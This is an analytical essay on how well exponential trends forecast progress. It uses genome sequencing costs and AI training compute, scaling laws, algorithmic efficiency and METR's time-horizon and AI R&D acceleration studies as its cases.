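| September 2001 to July 2007 | $95.3 million to $8.9 million | 3.4 | 20 months |
| July 2007 to July 2011 | $8.9 million to $10,500 | 9.7 | 5 months |
| July 2011 to May 2022 | $10,500 to $525 | 4.3 | 30 months |
| Whole record | $95.3 million to $525 | 17.5 | 14 months |

The average halving time of 14 months is correct for the whole record but doesn't match the rate in any part of it. Costs at first fell slightly faster than Moore's Law would suggest, then about five times as fast, and since 2011 more slowly. More than half of the halvings came in less than a fifth of the time. *The Singularity is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024) reports that the cost has fallen by about 99.997% since 2005. That is 15 halvings, but the percentage doesn't show that most of them happened before 2012.

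The cost also fell unevenly during the slow years. According to NHGRI, it was still just above $4,000 in mid-2015 but below $1,500 by the end of the year. The cost had taken about four years to fall by a factor of 2.6 before that drop, which was slightly larger and took only a few months. It then took over six years to fall by a bit less than a factor of three.

These figures cover routine production. NHGRI counts staff, chemicals, overheads, the first stage of data processing and the sequencing machines, whose price it spreads over three years. It leaves out quality checks, project management, the development of new technology and almost all the work after a machine has read the DNA, such as assembling the pieces, finding where a person's genome differs from others and interpreting the differences. The figures are estimates for a genome of 3 billion bases, so they may not match what any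 actual project paid. They are also not adjusted for inflation, as Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023) points out, so the real fall is a little larger.

The choice of starting point can exaggerate the fall in cost. The United States spent about $2.7 billion on the Human Genome Project, but that sum also paid for maps, other species' genomes and research on ethics. NHGRI estimates that the first human sequence cost between $500 million and $1 billion, and that a second one would have cost about $50 million in 2003. Comparing the $2.7 billion with the $525 of 2022 adds almost five halvings to the 17.5 in the table.

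### What changed in January 2008

NHGRI's figures up to October 2007 are for Sanger sequencing, a method from the 1970s. An enzyme copies a stretch of DNA many times, and a few altered bases in the mixture stop each copy at a random point. This produces copies of every possible length, each with a coloured dye that identifies its last base. The machine sorts the copies by length and reads the colours in order. It can read only one stretch of 500 to 600 bases per tube at a time, so reading more DNA takes more tubes or more time.

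From January 2008, the figures are for "second-generation" machines, which read a huge number of DNA fragments at once. Genetic Literacy Project's *The $100 genome* (2023) describes how machines from Illumina, the leading manufacturer, do this. The laboratory breaks the DNA into short single strands and spreads them over a glass surface. Coloured tags attach to the bases, a laser lights up the tags, and a camera records their colours. Each picture captures the next base of every fragment, so millions of fragments share the cost of one round of chemicals and machine time.

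It also gave engineers something they could keep improving by fitting more fragments onto each surface, as chipmakers had done with transistors. The cost data fit this explanation. Between July 2007 and January 2008 the cost fell from $8.9 million to about $3 million, which is only 1.5 halvings. The other eight came over the next three and a half years, as the new machines improved. By July 2011 sequencing was about 12 and a half years ahead of its earlier trend, although no single quarter's gain was close to that large. AI Impacts found the same pattern in superconductors, where a jump began a period of faster progress.

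NHGRI's table makes the change look a little more abrupt than it was, because the entire series switches from one method to the other between two quarterly figures. The new machines read only 75 to 150 bases at a stretch, and such short pieces are hard to put together. From the switch onward, NHGRI therefore assumes that Illumina machines read each part of the genome 30 times on average instead of six, which raises the raw sequence needed for one genome from 18 billion bases to 90 billion. As a result, the cost per base fell by a factor five times as large as the cost per genome did. Over those four years, the cost per base halved every four months, while the cost per genome halved every five.

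Thirty readings are enough only because laboratories can compare the pieces with the finished sequence from the Human Genome Project. Sequencing a species for the first time with the same machines would take more work. Sequencing a human genome was cheap in 2011 partly because governments had already paid for that expensive project.

### Two forecasts that failed

In an article published in the last quarter of 2007, Kurzweil wrote that exponential growth is smooth and that "there are no discontinuities". NHGRI's next sequencing cost figure was the first for the new machines.

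Suppose a forecaster in July 2007 had started from the current cost of sequencing a genome, $8.9 million, and assumed that it would halve every two years, as in Moore's Law. The forecast for July 2011 would have been $2.2 million, more than 200 times the actual cost of $10,500. Most of the error would have remained if the forecaster had instead measured sequencing's own halving period, 20 months, and used that. The forecast would then have been about $1.8 million, still nearly 170 times too high.

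In July 2011 the same forecaster could have learned from this and used the new rate, which was based on 17 quarterly figures, more than three times as many points as Moore had in 1965. At five months per halving, the cost would halve 24 times in the next ten years, reaching $0.0006 in July 2021. NHGRI's figure for May 2022 is $525, more than 800,000 times the July 2021 forecast.

Forecasts of dates would have been more accurate than forecasts of costs, but still poor. The cost dropped below $1,500 in late 2015. Extending the earlier rate from July 2007 would have put this at the end of 2028, 13 years too late. Extending the rate of the boom from July 2011 would have put it in September 2012, three years too early.

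Some knowledge of the technology would have helped with both forecasts. Companies were already making second-generation machines in 2007, so someone who visited the right laboratories could have predicted a break in the trend, though probably not its size. In 2011, someone who looked at what the money paid for could have ruled out a price of a sixteenth of a cent, because a technician still has to prepare each sample and the chemicals cost money. Moore had reasoned in much the same way in 1975.

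### Prices in 2026

NHGRI has published no newer costs, so the only way to track the cost of sequencing since 2022 is through the prices companies charge. NHGRI warns that a price can be higher or lower than the underlying cost, and companies differ in what their prices include.

| Company | Announced price | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Illumina, 2022 | $200 | A genome on its NovaSeq X machines |
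| Illumina, February 2026 | $395 (list price) | A more complete genome, with consumables and data analysis |
| Human Longevity, August 2026 | $599 | A consumer test with a report written by AI |
| Ultima Genomics, October 2026 | $60 | A genome at the usual 30-fold coverage, on its high-volume machines |

Illumina (2026) charges more for its newer product because that product covers regions that are hard to sequence with ordinary short reads. Human Longevity (2026) sells to the public and includes results in an app. Ultima Genomics (2026) offers the lowest price. It puts the DNA on silicon wafers and has just doubled the number of fragments each wafer can hold.

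Ultima's price for a genome fell from $100, announced in 2022, to $60 in October 2026, a halving period of roughly six years. Starting instead from NHGRI's $525 in May 2022 gives 3.1 halvings in 53 months, or one every 17 months, which would suggest that the fast decline has resumed. That halving period is about a quarter as long, but it comes from comparing NHGRI's costs with Ultima's price, whereas the six-year estimate at least uses prices from the same company.

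The $60 price is also realistic only for a busy laboratory. In February, Ultima Genomics advertised its new machines starting at $850,000. If a laboratory buys one at that price and sequences 30,000 genomes a year for three years, the machine adds about $9 to the cost of each genome. With a tenth as many samples, it adds $94, which is more than the advertised price of the genome.

Competition affects these prices as much as engineering does. Sequencing a genome cost about $600 before Ultima's first announcement, according to the Genetic Literacy Project, and Illumina was soon offering it for $200. Prices can fall faster because a new company has entered the market, even if the technology is improving at the same rate as before.

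### Cheap sequencing and medicine

Most people who followed the falling cost of sequencing cared about it because they expected better medicine. In 1998 Collins and colleagues predicted accurate DNA-based tests and treatments but gave no date. In *Biocomputation*, Kurzweil expected many of the new biotechnologies to be mature in 10 to 15 years, or between 2015 and 2020.

James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted that in 50 years people would be able to eat as much as they liked and stay slim. In 2007, Kurzweil thought a drug that blocked a gene in fat cells would make this possible in five to ten years. Powerful weight-loss drugs arrived in the early 2020s, far sooner than Watson expected but some years later than Kurzweil did. However, they work mainly by reducing appetite, so people who take them eat less.

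Kurzweil's example of a drug designed from an understanding of disease was torcetrapib, Pfizer's treatment for clogged arteries. It did well in early trials, and Pfizer planned to spend a record $1 billion on the final ones. Pfizer stopped development in 2006 after more patients died on the drug than without it. A footnote to Kurzweil's article reports this, although the text above it still praises the drug. He would defend himself as he did in his reply to Allen, by arguing that technology is predictable as a whole even if single projects are not, which can be tested with figures for the whole industry.

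In "Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency" (2012), Jack Scannell, Alex Blanckley, Helen Boldon and Brian Warrington divided the number of new drugs approved by American regulators by the industry's inflation-adjusted research spending. The number of drugs per billion dollars had halved about every nine years since 1950, falling roughly 80-fold in total. They named this trend Eroom's Law, after Moore's Law with "Moore" spelled backwards. At that rate, the number of drugs approved per research dollar fell by about half in the same ten years in which sequencing became 9,000 times cheaper.

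The tools had improved. Chemists could make hundreds of times as many molecules a year as before, and DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. Scannell and his co-authors thought these gains had been cancelled out because a new drug has to be better than all the good old ones, which are often cheap by then, and because regulators had become more cautious. They also suspected that companies had put too much faith in screening huge numbers of molecules, which may never have been the step that limited drug discovery. Torcetrapib passed that step easily but failed in patients, and cheap sequencing could not have saved Pfizer much of the $1 billion it spent.

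In "Breaking Eroom's Law" (2020), Michael Ringel, Scannell and two colleagues reported that drug research output per dollar had been rising since about 2010, after 60 years of decline. They considered better genetic knowledge of disease one of the likely reasons. If they are right, sequencing did eventually help, but the benefit was modest, and nobody could have predicted when it would come by extrapolating the cost of sequencing a genome.

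Doctors had a similar wait for useful results. In 2010, ten years after the draft genome, the journalist Nicholas Wade wrote that medicine had yet to see any large part of the promised benefits (quoted in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*). In *More than Moore's Mores*, the historian Joseph November (2018) describes a small 2014 study in which sequencing patients' whole genomes led to little except confusion and waste, because each patient had a very large number of unusual variants that nobody could interpret. NHGRI had the best data on sequencing costs but did not use them to predict when medicine would improve. In 2011, the year the cost of a genome fell to $10,500, it advised anyone waiting for more effective healthcare to look beyond 2020.

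By 2023 doctors were using whole-genome sequencing for some cancer patients, people with undiagnosed illnesses and newborns in intensive care, according to the Genetic Literacy Project. It also cites studies in which nearly 12% of healthy people learned of a raised risk they could act on. But interpreting the results and counselling the patient often cost several thousand dollars. If they cost $3,000 and sequencing costs $500, halving the cost of sequencing again reduces the total by 7%. Human Longevity's $599 test suggests that AI may now be making interpretation cheaper too, although a report in an app isn't equivalent to a specialist's advice.

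Kurzweil has acknowledged the difference between reading a genome and understanding it. In an essay on his website, he calls the sequence finished in 2003 the beginning of "another even more daunting process". Only about 3% of the genome codes for proteins, and biologists then have to find out how some 23,000 proteins fold and interact. His predicted dates for medical advances depended on this later work, but the exponential growth he had measured was in sequencing.

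### What the two sides can claim

Kurzweil's rate was surprisingly accurate over the long run. In the same essay, he says the cost of sequencing was halving every year. Starting from $8.9 million in July 2007, that rate gives about $560,000 for July 2011, which is 53 times too high and means sequencing was nearly six years ahead of his schedule. For May 2022 it gives about $310, within a factor of two of the actual $525, which put sequencing about nine months behind schedule.

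Some of that accuracy is luck, since nothing in the theory requires a slump to cancel out a boom. Still, the forecast was much more accurate than the two that extended the latest trend, which should make critics hesitate to call long-run doubling periods useless. The sceptics of the 1990s, who judged the Human Genome Project by the share already complete, were wrong.

The critics have the stronger argument about timing. A laboratory that planned its work for 2011 using any halving period known in 2007 would have overestimated its sequencing costs by a factor of at least 50, and it could not have learned from past costs that new machines were about to change the rate. But the case doesn't support the claim that progress will be slow, because the unexpected change in 2008 made sequencing cheap years earlier than the trend implied. The medical forecasts, by contrast, were too optimistic, and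 a perfect prediction of the cost of a genome would have done little to correct them.

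## How much of AI's progress comes from computing power

Cheap DNA sequencing did little for medicine at first, because reading DNA was not the bottleneck. Moravec's forecast assumes that computing power is the bottleneck for AI. The evidence on this is much better now than in 1998, because developers have since increased training compute enormously.

### Who paid for the computing

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At 4.5-fold a year, it doubles every five and a half months. Over ten years, that rate gives a 3.4-million-fold increase, compared with 32-fold from Moore's Law alone.

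Comparing two well-documented models shows where the difference came from. AlexNet was trained in 2012 on two graphics cards, which cost about $500 each, in five to six days. In 2024 Meta trained the language model Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which sold for roughly $27,500 each. The chip-hours Meta reported equal 78 days of running all of those chips. Llama took about 80 million times as much computation as AlexNet, which is 26.3 doublings in 12 years, or one every five and a half months.

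| What grew | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar of chips | about 13 | 3.7 |
| Money spent on chips | about 450,000 | 18.8 |
| Length of training | about 14 | 3.8 |

The first row is probably too low, because AlexNet ran on gaming cards, which cost less than data-centre chips of the same speed. But even at the 49% a year that Epoch AI measured for recent AI chips, cheaper computing would have supplied only 6.9 of the 26.3 doublings, about a quarter. In Epoch AI's breakdown of the growth since 2018, the number of chips also contributed more than longer training or faster chips.

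Moravec blamed AI's decades of slow progress on researchers' shrinking budgets, which cancelled out the gains from better chips. Since 2012, budgets have grown, adding to those gains. This supports his view that AI needed more computing power, but it weakens his forecasting method, because extrapolating the price of computing would have missed most of the increase in computing power used for AI.

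It also makes the increase harder to extrapolate. US spending on computing for AI rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, according to *AI oversight is difficult*, an issue of the newsletter Import AI. If spending kept growing about 2.4 times a year, it would reach about $7.7 trillion in four more years, a quarter of the current US economy. Training runs can't keep getting longer either, since at some point a developer would finish sooner by waiting for better chips. If spending and training times both stopped growing, training compute would double only as fast as the price-performance of chips, about every 1.7 years.

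### What a scaling law predicts

Developers were willing to spend so much partly because they could predict one result of spending it. A language model learns by guessing the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its "loss" measures how badly it guesses. In "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as training compute C rises, provided that the model and its data grow in the right proportions:

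loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3.4%, so halving the loss takes 20 doublings, or a million times as much compute. Forecasters can use this relationship because it held over many orders of magnitude.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the formula in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022). For a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens, they estimated

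loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Training takes about 6 · N · D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 in the formula is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because even a perfect reader can't always guess the next word. The paper's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.94. That is the same uncertainty as choosing among 6.9 equally likely tokens. Ten times the compute, split evenly between a larger model and more data, would reduce the 6.9 to about 6.5.

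Nobody can tell from the loss alone whether a larger model will be able to write a legal contract or find a bug, because loss is an average over all kinds of text, and an important skill may affect only a few tokens in a million. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It could also predict the success rate on a set of programming problems. But earlier models had done worse as they grew on a test of judging whether a gamble had been wise regardless of its outcome, and GPT-4 reversed that trend.

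Some skills seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, including arithmetic, on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones did well. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability p¹⁰. As p rises steadily from 50% to 95%, success on the task goes from 0.1% to 60%, with most of the gain at the end.

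This explains the jump, but the jump is still a problem for forecasting, since an employer cares about the finished task. To predict when AI will acquire a skill, a forecaster needs a second curve that links loss to success, which is hard to draw until some model has begun to succeed. Moravec hoped to avoid this problem by using the brain as a benchmark. Scaling laws provide no such benchmark, because they don't show what loss corresponds to human ability.

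### Better algorithms

More computation lowers a model's loss, and so do better algorithms, which reach the same loss with less computation. Researchers often multiply training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency and call the product effective compute. If training compute doubles and a new method halves the computation needed, effective compute quadruples.

In 2013 Grace compared how much algorithms and hardware had contributed to progress over several decades in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that she found better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware, mostly in small steps that looked fairly smooth over several years. She considered these figures optimistic because people notice and measure the problems on which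 progress is fast.

A broader survey supports her warning. In "How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?" (2021), Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson used textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each made up of the known ways to solve one problem. Nearly half had barely improved, while 14% had improved far more than hardware. The median family improved faster on larger problems, by 6% a year for problems with a thousand data points, 15% for a million and 28% for a billion.

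Sorting a list is a simple example. A naive method takes about n² steps for n items, and a good one about n · log₂ n. With a thousand items the good method is 100 times as fast, and with a million it is 50,000 times as fast. The gain from this one discovery therefore keeps growing as people sort longer lists.

For some years, the standard estimate of progress in language-model methods was a steady rate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a scaling law with an added term for the passage of time to more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023. In their preferred model, better methods alone double effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over ten years, the slow end of that range gives a 340-fold gain and the fast end a 100-million-fold gain, so the rate was much less certain than the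 single figure suggests.

If the 8.4-month doubling period for algorithms is right, algorithms contributed 1.4 doublings a year and training compute about 2.2. Cheaper chips supplied about 0.6 of the doublings in compute, only a sixth of the total of 3.6. This is the weakest point in any attempt to predict AI's timing from the price of computing, because a trend that explains a sixth of the growth can continue unchanged while the total speeds up or slows down. That share may understate the importance of chips, though, because developers might never have spent so much if computing had stayed expensive.

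### One invention that grew with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* casts doubt on the idea that algorithms improve at a steady rate of their own. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho's team had implied for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with and without each major innovation of the period. The innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain. Others, whose effects they estimated from published work, contributed less than another factor of ten.

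Gundlach and Fogelson's team found most of the missing gain when they varied the size of the models. Before 2017 the standard language model was the LSTM, a network that processes text one token at a time. Its replacement, the transformer, can process a whole passage at once. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute rises, so its advantage grows with scale. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. Altogether, the team could explain a gain of nearly 7,000-fold for the largest models, but only about 20-fold for small ones.

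Suppose, using invented numbers, that the old method's loss falls with compute C as C^(−0.04) and the new method's as C^(−0.05), and that they perform equally well at one unit of compute. To match the new method at C units, the old one needs C^1.25 units, which is C^0.25 times as much. The new method's advantage therefore grows from tenfold at 10,000 units to a thousandfold at a trillion units, without any further invention.

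A twentyfold gain in 11 years is 4.3 doublings, or one every two and a half years, which is slower than Moore's Law. The much faster gain at the frontier came largely from one invention, whose benefits grew gradually as developers bought more computing. Ho's team could therefore measure a fairly steady trend even though progress came in jumps. For the same reason, adding up separate contributions from computing and algorithms, as in the calculation above, also credits algorithms with gains that would not exist without the computing.

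The small-scale experiments are not conclusive. The estimates of the largest gains depend on extrapolating the curves for LSTMs far beyond the largest ones Gundlach and Fogelson's team trained, and the threefold gap between 7,000 and 22,000 remains unexplained.

An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works out what this means for forecasts. The usual model is

C = A · T

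where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A becomes a hundred times better, capability rises a hundredfold even if nobody buys another chip. The appendix contrasts this with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) · T

Here a better algorithm helps only up to the level of compute available to use it. When A is already above T, further discoveries add nothing until developers have more computing, while doubling the computing quadruples capability. Even if an AI invented new algorithms, they would not increase capability until more data centres were built. The appendix also offers a less restrictive explanation, that researchers may have found methods suited to large scales because their employers kept increasing the scale. With fixed computing, they might have found a different kind.

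### If growth in computing slows

In "Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns" (2025), Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated how slower growth in training compute would affect AI time horizons. They assumed that a model's time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and that algorithms improve because companies use computing power for research. Training compute and time horizons had both grown at constant rates since 2019, roughly three- to fourfold a year. From this they derived that the two growth rates must be proportional, so if training compute took twice as long to double, the time horizon would too.

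OpenAI projects that its computing power will grow more slowly in later years. In a model that uses this projection, AI completes month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than under simple extrapolation.

Their central assumption is hard to test because both quantities grew exponentially, which is also why Moore's Law and Wright's Law are hard to tell apart. The assumption also rules out the possibility that AI could speed up research on algorithms by itself.

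AI's progress may already have outpaced growth in computing power once. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a case in which time horizons double every 3.5 months for two years, instead of every seven, and then return to the old rate. They would end up about ten times as long as on the old trend, without any faster growth in computing costs. The post attributes the faster rate to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives a more tentative explanation, because within the same few months developers began using more reinforcement learning, more computing per answer and models that reason in writing.

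### METR's study of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the closest look any outsider has had at what drives progress inside a leading AI company. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees. They also saw test scores of unreleased models, figures for training compute, measures of algorithmic efficiency, headcounts and internal surveys, according to the long extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

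METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that pace, the company made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. The unreleased models affect this result, since an earlier estimate without the newest of them, published with Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

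The estimate depends heavily on the choice of comparison. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. The all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

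METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Earlier in the year, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had raised that possibility about a jump in test results, and METR's finding counts against it in Anthropic's case. Training compute was still growing, however, and steady growth in compute could explain much of the old rate of progress while something else explained the increase.

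METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but that other causes had played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI mainly assisted human researchers and made few important contributions on its own.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated what such an acceleration requires. She did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. Her calculation starts from effective compute and has three steps:

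1. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must supply the whole increase. If they used to contribute half of all progress, they have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If they contributed two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the work done, so researchers have to work four to nine times as fast.
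3. Faster discovery also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, the speed-up needed just to hold the new pace is higher still, perhaps tenfold.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate from a few months before. Cotra found this surprisingly close to her own figure. The agreement means little, however, because METR considered the polls very weak evidence and Cotra's result is sensitive to the second step. If experiments matter twice as much as researchers' work, the required speed-up is the cube of two to three, or 8 to 27 times, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

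### The dispute over the cause

Outsiders can't determine how much of AI's progress comes from computing power, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists the missing evidence, including the breakdown of progress between computing, data and algorithms, which a forecaster would need. Anthropic's McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, he argues that publishing the causes of progress would also show competitors how to go faster.

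Even with access to the evidence, METR was uncertain too. Much of the redacted material could be interpreted in several ways, and METR said that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together, according to a German translation of the report on uncutnews.ch, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so progress on vaguer work may have accelerated less. But it also listed reasons why it might have underestimated the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen again.

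The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the gain, but they leave open how much came from AI. The technology writer Ramez Naam, who reports their argument in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, adds that part of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its competitors.

This conflicts with METR's findings less than it seems to. METR ruled out faster growth in *training compute*, but a company can also spend more on researchers, data, experiments and the AI agents that help with its research. METR would count some of that spending as a contribution from AI, since an agent that runs thousands of experiments uses a great deal of computing. A steady total also doesn't rule out a change in how Anthropic used its training compute. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, Hanson mentions a shift towards reinforcement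 learning as one of several rival explanations, along with a one-time jump and scores that rise because developers aim at the tests.

If higher spending produced most of the acceleration, progress will slow when investors stop increasing their budgets, much as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker expect. If AI produced most of it, better models could speed up the work on their successors. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

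Even then, the process would sustain itself only if each improvement in AI sped up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that this speedup was five to ten times too small. He wrote that before METR published its study, and he acknowledged that he could be wrong and that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

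## How steady measured AI progress has been since 2019

A forecaster needs to know how fast AI has been improving before asking whether it now speeds up its own development. Ordinary test scores are a poor basis for a doubling period because they stop rising once models answer nearly every question correctly. METR's time horizons instead measure models in hours of human work, which have no upper limit. Researchers and investors now study METR's chart for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or tapering off, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, which compares the chart to Moore's Law.

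### How METR measures a time horizon

METR tests models on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed. It pays skilled professionals to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, an average that a single very slow attempt does not distort much. Where METR has no reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate. Each model then attempts every task several times.

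METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. In the version that METR (2026) sets out, the probability that a model completes a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for the length at which p is 80% gives

80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

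In March 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. Its 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore reduces the length of tasks the model can be given to about a tenth.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a model with a 12-hour horizon does not have an even chance on every 12-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics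 problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a 1,000-hour task, because people could split them up.

### The estimated doubling period

METR's first results, in March 2025, showed the longest time horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR noted that the doubling period might have shortened to three to five months in 2024. That estimate rested on only six models, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026.

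In January 2026, METR revised its task set and measured 14 models again. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The doubling period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old figures for the earliest models. The doubling period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

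Most of that change came from the new set of tasks, on which the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower early points and higher late ones made the trend line steeper, so the doubling period since 2023 became a fifth shorter even though the models had not changed. METR considered the new set better but said it probably reflected a slightly different underlying trend.

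The new set soon became too easy as well. In May 2026 METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because too few of its tasks were that hard. In November it introduced longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates a doubling period of about 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers.

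### A forecast from March 2025

The best public model in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about an hour. Over the twenty months from then to November 2026, a doubling period of seven months gives 2.9 doublings, or a horizon of about 7 hours. A period of four months gives five doublings, or 32 hours. METR has also published other doubling periods, which give different horizons.

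| Doubling period | Where it comes from | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | All models since 2019, as of March 2025 | 7 hours |
| 165 days | Models since 2023, old tasks | 13 hours |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, tasks of January 2026 | 25 hours |
| 4 months | A round number within METR's range for 2024 | 32 hours |
| 3.6 months | METR's estimate of November 2026 | 47 hours |
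| 89 days | Models since 2024, tasks of January 2026 | 115 hours |

The seven-month period, which used the most data, gave a forecast about a quarter of the 27 hours that METR reported. The 89-day period gave a forecast more than four times too high. An accurate forecast required discarding the data from before 2023 without relying too heavily on the newest results, and the data available in March 2025 did not show how much of the earlier data to discard. Only the first and fourth rows were available then, so the 131-day forecast was close partly because of hindsight.

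Ignoring older data is not a safe general rule either, as the forecast based on the boom years of genome sequencing showed. In March 2025, it could have helped to know why the pace might have changed. A few months earlier, developers had begun releasing reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their release was a reason to give the recent points more weight, but it did not indicate how long the faster pace would last.

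The forecast was less wrong about the date than about the level, as is usual with fast exponential growth. At seven months per doubling, the horizon would have reached 27 hours in December 2027, about 13 months later than it actually did.

The comparison is imperfect because METR measured the starting point and the end point on different sets of tasks. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months implies a doubling every 4.2 months, slower than METR's own figure of 3.6 months. Starting later gives an even slower rate. In January METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, at 5 hours 20 minutes, and growing from there to 27 hours in a year would mean doubling every five months. Progress may have slowed, or the harder tasks may give shorter horizons for the same ability, and two end points measured on different tasks aren't enough to tell which.

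The best guess in *METR Time Horizons* was that growth would start to slow in 2026 and return to the seven-month doubling period in 2027, once developers could no longer expand reinforcement learning so quickly. METR's November estimate shows no return to the old rate so far, though a trend fitted to many months of data would be slow to show a recent change.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

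In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had really sped up, using four measures of ability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics tests
- an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems

Because the time horizon is in logarithms, acceleration on that measure means that the doubling period itself has been shrinking.

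Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to each measure. Three were a straight line, a line that could bend once, and a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The other five could steepen over time, and ranged from a line with a slight upward curve to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date.

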